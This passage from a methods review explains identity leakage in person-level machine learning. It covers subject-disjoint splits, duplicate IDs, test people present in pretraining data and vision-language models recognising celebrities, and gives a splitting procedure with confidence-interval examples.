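The dementia review gives a better comparison, because all the studies used recordings from the same group of people. Miltiadous and colleagues sorted the studies into three tiers. Studies in the strictest tier used different people for training and testing, tested on several splits and met all the other criteria. Those in the middle tier also kept people separate but had weaknesses such as relying on a single split. The weakest tier contained studies in which the same people appeared in training and test data, the test data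 influenced the choice of features or settings, or the description was too unclear to reproduce. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the average accuracy was 82.1% in the strictest tier, 89% in the middle and 97.1% in the weakest.

Overlapping people cannot explain all of this difference. Of the 11 studies that the reviewers marked for overlap, ten reported an accuracy for this task, with an average of 98.5%. The ten other studies in the weakest tier that reported an accuracy averaged 96.0%, almost as high. Most of them had another kind of leakage, such as using the test data to choose features. Some may also have had overlap that the reviewers could not detect.

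The epilepsy review found no clear tendency for studies with a higher risk of bias to report higher scores. This is only weak evidence that the split doesn't affect scores, because the risk ratings also covered many other faults and every study had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two areas.

These averages can't explain why a particular paper reported a high score. Three dementia studies in the middle tier reported 95% to 96% accuracy even though the reviewers judged that their training and test sets contained different people. Two used a single split with about 13 people in the test set, so classifying one more person correctly would add almost eight percentage points. The third held out each person in turn. A record-wise study might also have done nearly as well on new people, but checking this would require rerunning its method with a subject-disjoint split.

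### Has practice changed?

Practice has improved in the small field of predicting sex from eye images. In the list by Bobeldyk and Ross, only one of the four papers published before 2015 specified a subject-disjoint split. All eight papers from 2015 to 2018, including earlier work by Bobeldyk and Ross, did so for at least one dataset. Five of these eight used the Gender-from-Iris dataset, which has only one image of each iris.

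At least 70% of the dementia studies from 2023 to 2025 apparently tested only on people not seen in training, compared with 27% in the earlier EEG survey by Brookshire and colleagues. The difference may reflect the choice of studies more than a change in practice. The dementia review covers only journal papers on one well-documented dataset, and the dataset's creators co-wrote it. Eight of the 11 studies marked for overlap are dated 2025, so the problem had not disappeared.

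Other reviews from 2026 also describe testing on people seen in training as common, though without exact counts. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 31% of studies cut brain images into slices or patches, and that few of those using neural networks on these pieces reported splitting by person. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a review of autism diagnosis from brain recordings, found several studies that split by sample and only a few that split by subject. No one has repeated an earlier survey with the same search and coding rules, so there is no reliable measure of how the practice has changed across fields.

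Some of the remaining overlap comes from the datasets themselves. The UCR archive contains 128 datasets for classifying measurements over time, each with a fixed split into training and test sets. According to *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), 24 of these splits handle subjects wrongly for the task. In one dataset of hand movements, all five subjects appear in both sets. A study that uses one of the faulty splits repeats the fault, even if it never mentions a random split.

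Other collections lack the information needed to separate people. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a brain-tumour benchmark with 3,064 MRI slices from only 233 patients and found that every published split was by image. Larger collections combine these slices with images that have no patient identifiers. In the official test set of one such collection, the researchers could trace only 201 images, or 12.6%, to the original benchmark. Of those, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set, but nobody can check the remaining test images for this overlap.

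## Building a subject-disjoint test, and when another split is right

If a dataset identifies the person behind every record, keeping anyone from appearing in both the training and test sets takes only a few extra lines of code. Mistakes are more likely in the steps around the split, where data from people in the test set can still influence the classifier.

### The procedure

1. List every person once, with their number of records and their labels. Two values of a fixed attribute under one ID point to an error in the label or the ID.
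2. Assign people, not records, to folds, and publish the assignment.
3. Balance the attribute across the folds by counting people. If one woman has as many recordings as ten men together, a fold containing these 11 people looks balanced when counted by recordings.
4. In each round, test on one fold, set aside another for validation and train on the rest. Use only the validation people to choose settings, compare classifiers and decide when to stop training.
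5. Use only the training people to calculate scaling factors, fill in missing values and select features.
6. Make altered copies of records after the split, and only of training records.
7. Score the test people once, after making all these choices. Continue until everyone has been in the test set, then repeat with new random folds.
8. Report the number of people, the average accuracy, and how much accuracy varies between people and between splits.

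Balancing matters most in small datasets. As with the four walkers, holding out one person changes the mix of labels left for training. If a dataset has ten women and ten men, holding out a woman leaves nine women and ten men, so a program that always gave the rarer training label would be right about everyone. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) gives the general rule that, with N cases labeled 0 or 1, the average training label is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out label is 1 than when it is 0. Test folds of two women and two men avoid this problem because they always leave equal numbers of women and men for training. In the exchange among Little and colleagues, Varoquaux also advises against holding out one case at a time, because a single case measures error poorly, and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

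The validation people must differ from the test people because researchers often stop training a network when its validation score stops improving. If the same people also provide the test score, training stops at the point where the network scores best on them. Del Pup and colleagues compared the two arrangements by holding out one person at a time. For the two disease tasks, fewer than 10% of people had a higher median accuracy when training was stopped using someone else's data. The best network also changed. When one person served both purposes, one of the deeper networks had a median balanced accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's disease, but with separate validation people, the smallest of the four networks did best.

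Validating on people kept out of both training and testing takes more computation. With 20 people held out one at a time, pairing each test person with each of the other 19 for validation requires 20 × 19 = 380 training runs. With five folds of four people, pairing each test fold with each of the other four folds requires 5 × 4 = 20 runs.

Some data preparation is exempt from the fifth step. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, explain that researchers can clean the whole dataset and convert its formats before splitting, because neither task depends on other people's values. Adjusting each test person's records to that person's own average, as in the emotion experiments, is fair only if the finished system would also have several unlabelled records of each new person.

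### Twenty people with fifty records each

Suppose ten women and ten men each contribute 50 voice recordings, and a classifier predicts the speaker's sex from each recording. A researcher divides the speakers into five folds, each with two women and two men. Each round uses 600 recordings from 12 people for training, 200 from four others for validation and 200 from the remaining four for testing. After five rounds, the researcher has a test result for each of the 1,000 recordings.

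Suppose the classifier is right about every recording from 15 people and wrong about every recording from the other five. Real results are less extreme, but errors tend to cluster by person when the attribute is fixed. A woman with an unusually low voice has it in all her recordings, and the correct answer is the same each time, so a classifier that gets one recording wrong is likely to get the others wrong too.

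The accuracy is 75%. Treating the 1,000 recordings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The correct calculation here counts people, 15 out of 20, and gives an interval of 53% to 89%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the classifier being right about one record and being right about another from the same person. With n people and m records each, the test is as informative as this number of independent records:

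nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Data | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50 records each | 1,000 | 39 | 20 |
| 20 people, 100 records each | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 people, 50 records each | 2,000 | 78 | 40 |

When ρ is 0.5, doubling the number of people doubles the information, but doubling the records per person adds almost none. For an attribute that varies within a person, such as anger, ρ is usually lower, because the classifier may recognise it in one recording and miss it in the next. More records per person then help more, but the effective number can never exceed n/ρ.

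Researchers can estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ by resampling people. They draw 20 people at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keep all of each person's records and recalculate the accuracy. After they do this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the accuracies gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, resampled people in this way for IJB-C, a standard face-recognition test. Its 15.6 million comparisons between different people involve only 3,531 people. At a threshold that wrongly matches one comparison in 10,000, they were as informative as 1.2 million independent comparisons.

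Resampling the test results does not show how much the score depends on who was in the training set. Del Pup and colleagues found that, in the disease tasks, moving one person from training to validation sometimes changed the accuracy on the same test person by nearly 100 percentage points. Repeating the procedure with new folds reveals this instability but does not increase the number of people in the dataset.

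### Wrong, duplicate and missing identities

Splitting by ID keeps the people in the training and test sets separate only if each person has exactly one ID. Web collections often list one person under several. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found photographs of Arnold Schwarzenegger under three IDs in MS1MV2, a collection of 5.8 million images used to train face-recognition networks. A split by ID could have put him in both sets. Sometimes one person's folder also contains photographs of somebody else.

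Researchers can look for duplicate IDs by comparing embeddings. Dai and colleagues linked IDs whose face similarity exceeded a chosen cut-off and treated each linked group as one person. In MS1MV3, a later version of the same collection with 93,431 IDs, they found 2,357 linked pairs and no group larger than seven IDs. A very large group suggests that the cut-off is too low and has merged chains of different people who look alike.

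For a subject-disjoint split, it is better to merge too many IDs than too few, as long as no enormous group forms. Merging two different people by mistake does little harm because it only forces them into the same set, whereas missing a duplicate can put the same person in both the training and test sets.

If a dataset has no subject IDs, researchers can group records by similarity or by other information, such as the recording session. If neither works, they cannot claim that the split is subject-disjoint, but they can still test the classifier on another dataset whose participants were recruited separately.

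### People in the pretraining data

Even if a researcher splits a dataset perfectly by person, the network they start from may already have been trained on the test people in another dataset. Wu and colleagues searched the training collection MS1MV2 for the people in LFW, one of the most widely used face-recognition tests. For each test photograph, a program selected the two most similar training photographs, and human annotators judged whether either showed the same person. They found 47% of the test people in the training collection. A follow-up, *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), found 499 of the 500 people from another test there, and all 388 from a test drawn from AgeDB, whose photographs researchers also use for age estimation.

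Publishers of training collections sometimes try to remove people who appear in standard tests. The creators of WebFace42M, which has about two million identities, reported doing so for IJB-C, but Dai and colleagues flagged 14.3% of the IJB-C subjects as probably still present. An annotator checked 100 flagged subjects and confirmed about 69% of those they could judge, which suggests a true overlap of about 10%. In 42 cases, the matching training image was too poor to judge. The estimate ranges from about 7% if all of these are false matches to about 11% if all are real.

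Their method can work for other audits. They used a matching program trained on a different collection, because one trained on WebFace42M would recognise the people in it unusually well. To set the cut-off for a match, they took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each person's own entry and recorded the best match among the roughly two million others. They chose a cut-off that only 0.1% of these false matches exceeded.

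The source of a dataset is also a strong hint. In the same audit, Dai and colleagues flagged 60% and 49% of the people in two masked-face datasets collected from lists of Chinese celebrities, but almost nobody in three datasets of photographs taken for research.

The effect of this overlap on face recognition depends on how researchers measure it. In their follow-up, Wu and colleagues trained networks with and without the overlapping people and found average differences of only 0.03 to 0.13 percentage points in accuracy. Dai and colleagues kept a network fixed and removed the overlapping people from the test set. At a threshold that wrongly matches one pair in a million, the share of genuine matches the network missed rose from 1.4% to 19.1%. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. However, celebrities who appear in both collections may also have clearer photographs,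 which could explain some of the increase.

These experiments did not measure attribute inference. Face-recognition networks train on identities, usually without labels for sex or age, so they have no stored attribute labels to reproduce. They may still produce better embeddings for people in their training data, which could make an attribute classifier that uses those embeddings look more accurate than it would be for people the networks have not seen.

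### Models that already know the answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, raise a more serious problem, because their training text may give a celebrity's name, sex and year of birth. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, tested whether six such models use this knowledge to estimate age. They compared the models with MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator that had probably seen few celebrities in training. A model that relies on memory should disagree with MiVOLO more when it recognises the person.

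The extra disagreement was 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.16 years for Gemma 3. For the other four models it was at most 0.41 years, within the margin of error. The comparison photographs also showed celebrities, some of whom the models may have recognised, so the method could understate the effect.

Recognition made some estimates worse. Gemma 3 estimated that the actor Will Smith was 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32, apparently because it reported his age at about the time its training data ended. Telling the models to ignore any knowledge of the person made no significant difference. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activations away from the pattern associated with recognised people. This reduced the average error in eight of ten tests, including some on non-celebrities. They suggest that the models sometimes misidentify ordinary people as celebrities.

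Recognising celebrities could also raise a model's score for sex classification. A person's sex is normally the same in an old photograph as in a recent biography, so memory would usually give the right answer. Imgrund and colleagues expect the shortcut to extend to sex but did not test it, and there appears to be no published test.

A subject-disjoint split cannot rule out that a pretrained model has already seen the test people. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict sex and ethnicity from the embeddings of large pretrained models. One of these models, CLIP, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Splitting the benchmark by person stops the simple classifier from memorising the test people, but they may still be in CLIP's training data.

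A better test uses photographs taken after the pretraining data was collected, showing people who are unlikely to appear in that data. Imgrund and colleagues included 200 such images from a video platform. New photographs of celebrities would not be enough, because the model could still recognise the celebrities. Paplhám and Franc also recommend that researchers describe any pretraining data they used, so that others can check for overlap.

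### When the same people belong in both sets

The split should match the intended use. A classifier for strangers needs a subject-disjoint test, but some systems are meant for people whose data they already have:

| Intended use | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose new patients | other people | people absent from training |
| Adapt a device to one user | the user's earlier recordings | the same user's later recordings |
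| Follow a known patient | the patient's earlier visits | the same patient's later visits |
| Measure what an informed attacker can learn | labelled samples of the target | other samples of the target |

If a classifier is built for one user or a known patient, the test data should come later than the training data. A random split would let the classifier learn from Tuesday's and Thursday's data to predict Wednesday. Saeb and colleagues point out in their exchange with the two reviewers that a random split of a patient's records would use future knowledge of the illness to detect it in the past. Such a classifier only makes sense for attributes that can change, because nobody needs to predict a known patient's fixed attribute again.

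Wilimitis and Walsh give nearly the opposite advice. They suggest that a record-wise split might suit diagnosis at a particular visit, while a subject-disjoint split would suit prognosis over time. Asking who will use the classifier settles the disagreement more easily than choosing between diagnosis and prognosis. If a hospital's classifier is 70% accurate for new patients and 90% accurate for returning ones, and returning patients make up 30% of visits, overall accuracy will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%. Reporting the two figures separately lets another hospital calculate the overall accuracy for its own mix of patients.

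In privacy research, the right split depends on what the attacker already has. Öztürk and colleagues tested their method on people outside the attacker's labelled collection, so their results show how well it protects those people, but not people whose labelled templates the attacker already holds.

Some studies need both kinds of split. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, studied a simulated eye tracker whose raw images are unintelligible to people. They trained the tracker on 288 people and tested whether an attacker could identify 36 others. The attacker needed labelled images of these 36 people to identify them, so it received 75 of each person and was tested on 25 more.

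The attacker identified the right person in 99.7% of images when the researchers split the images at random, and in 96.7% when they tested on a separate block of consecutive images. With the largest possible time gap, the figure was 91.5%. Each person's images all came from one session, so these results do not show whether the attacker could identify someone who had taken the headset off and put it on again.

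### Cues that remain after the split

A subject-disjoint split does not remove cues that different people share. Each needs its own check:

| Cue | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Hospital or other site | Hold out whole sites. |
| Camera, microphone or other device | Test on a device absent from training, or record the same people with several devices. |
| Age | Test on groups matched for age, and measure how well age alone predicts the attribute. |
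| Cosmetics | Test on people without make-up, as in the iris studies. |

Varoquaux describes a study that held out whole sites to test whether signs of a condition in brain images carried over from one site to another. This check is most useful when every site has both patients and healthy people. If all the patients come from one hospital and all the healthy people from another, no split can separate the effect of the condition from that of the hospital.

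Training a classifier on the suspected cue alone shows how much that cue could contribute. Vimalkanth and Mitra gave their attacker only six numbers describing the position and brightness of each eye image, and it identified people with 95.5% accuracy. But this does not prove that the full classifier depends on the same cue. When they removed the linear effect of these six numbers from the raw images, accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 95.1%.

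Matching people on a cue also has drawbacks. Varoquaux points out that discarding people to balance a dataset leaves less training data, and a classifier trained only on people who kept still in a scanner may fail on those who move. Researchers can avoid both problems by training on everyone and matching only the test group, though the classifier may then still rely on the cue. Traits that correlate with the label by chance in a small group are harder to anticipate, and the best check is to test the classifier on a new group of people.

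### Reporting both splits

Researchers should report accuracy under both splits, the split gap and the number of people. The main result should be the score from the split that matches the intended use. Keeping the amount of training data equal across the two splits, as in the depression experiment, prevents a smaller training set from adding to the gap.

A small gap can have several explanations:

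- The attribute is easy to predict in anyone, so recognising people adds little.
- The classifier has learned little, so both scores are close to the baseline.
- Some people have two IDs, so the supposedly subject-disjoint test also includes people from the training set.
- The pretraining data included the test people, which could raise both scores.
- The classifier rarely uses identity.

Only the last of these explanations means that identity leakage is unimportant. The score on new people and its baseline help to separate the first two, and an audit of the IDs and pretraining data can test the next two. Shuffling the labels between people can reveal that the classifier recognizes individuals even when the gap does not show it.

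The gap is also uncertain. Suppose a classifier scores 98% under a record-wise split and is right about 19 of 20 new people, or 95%. The measured gap is three points, but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on new people runs from 76% to 99%, so the same result would be unsurprising if the true gap were 10 points.
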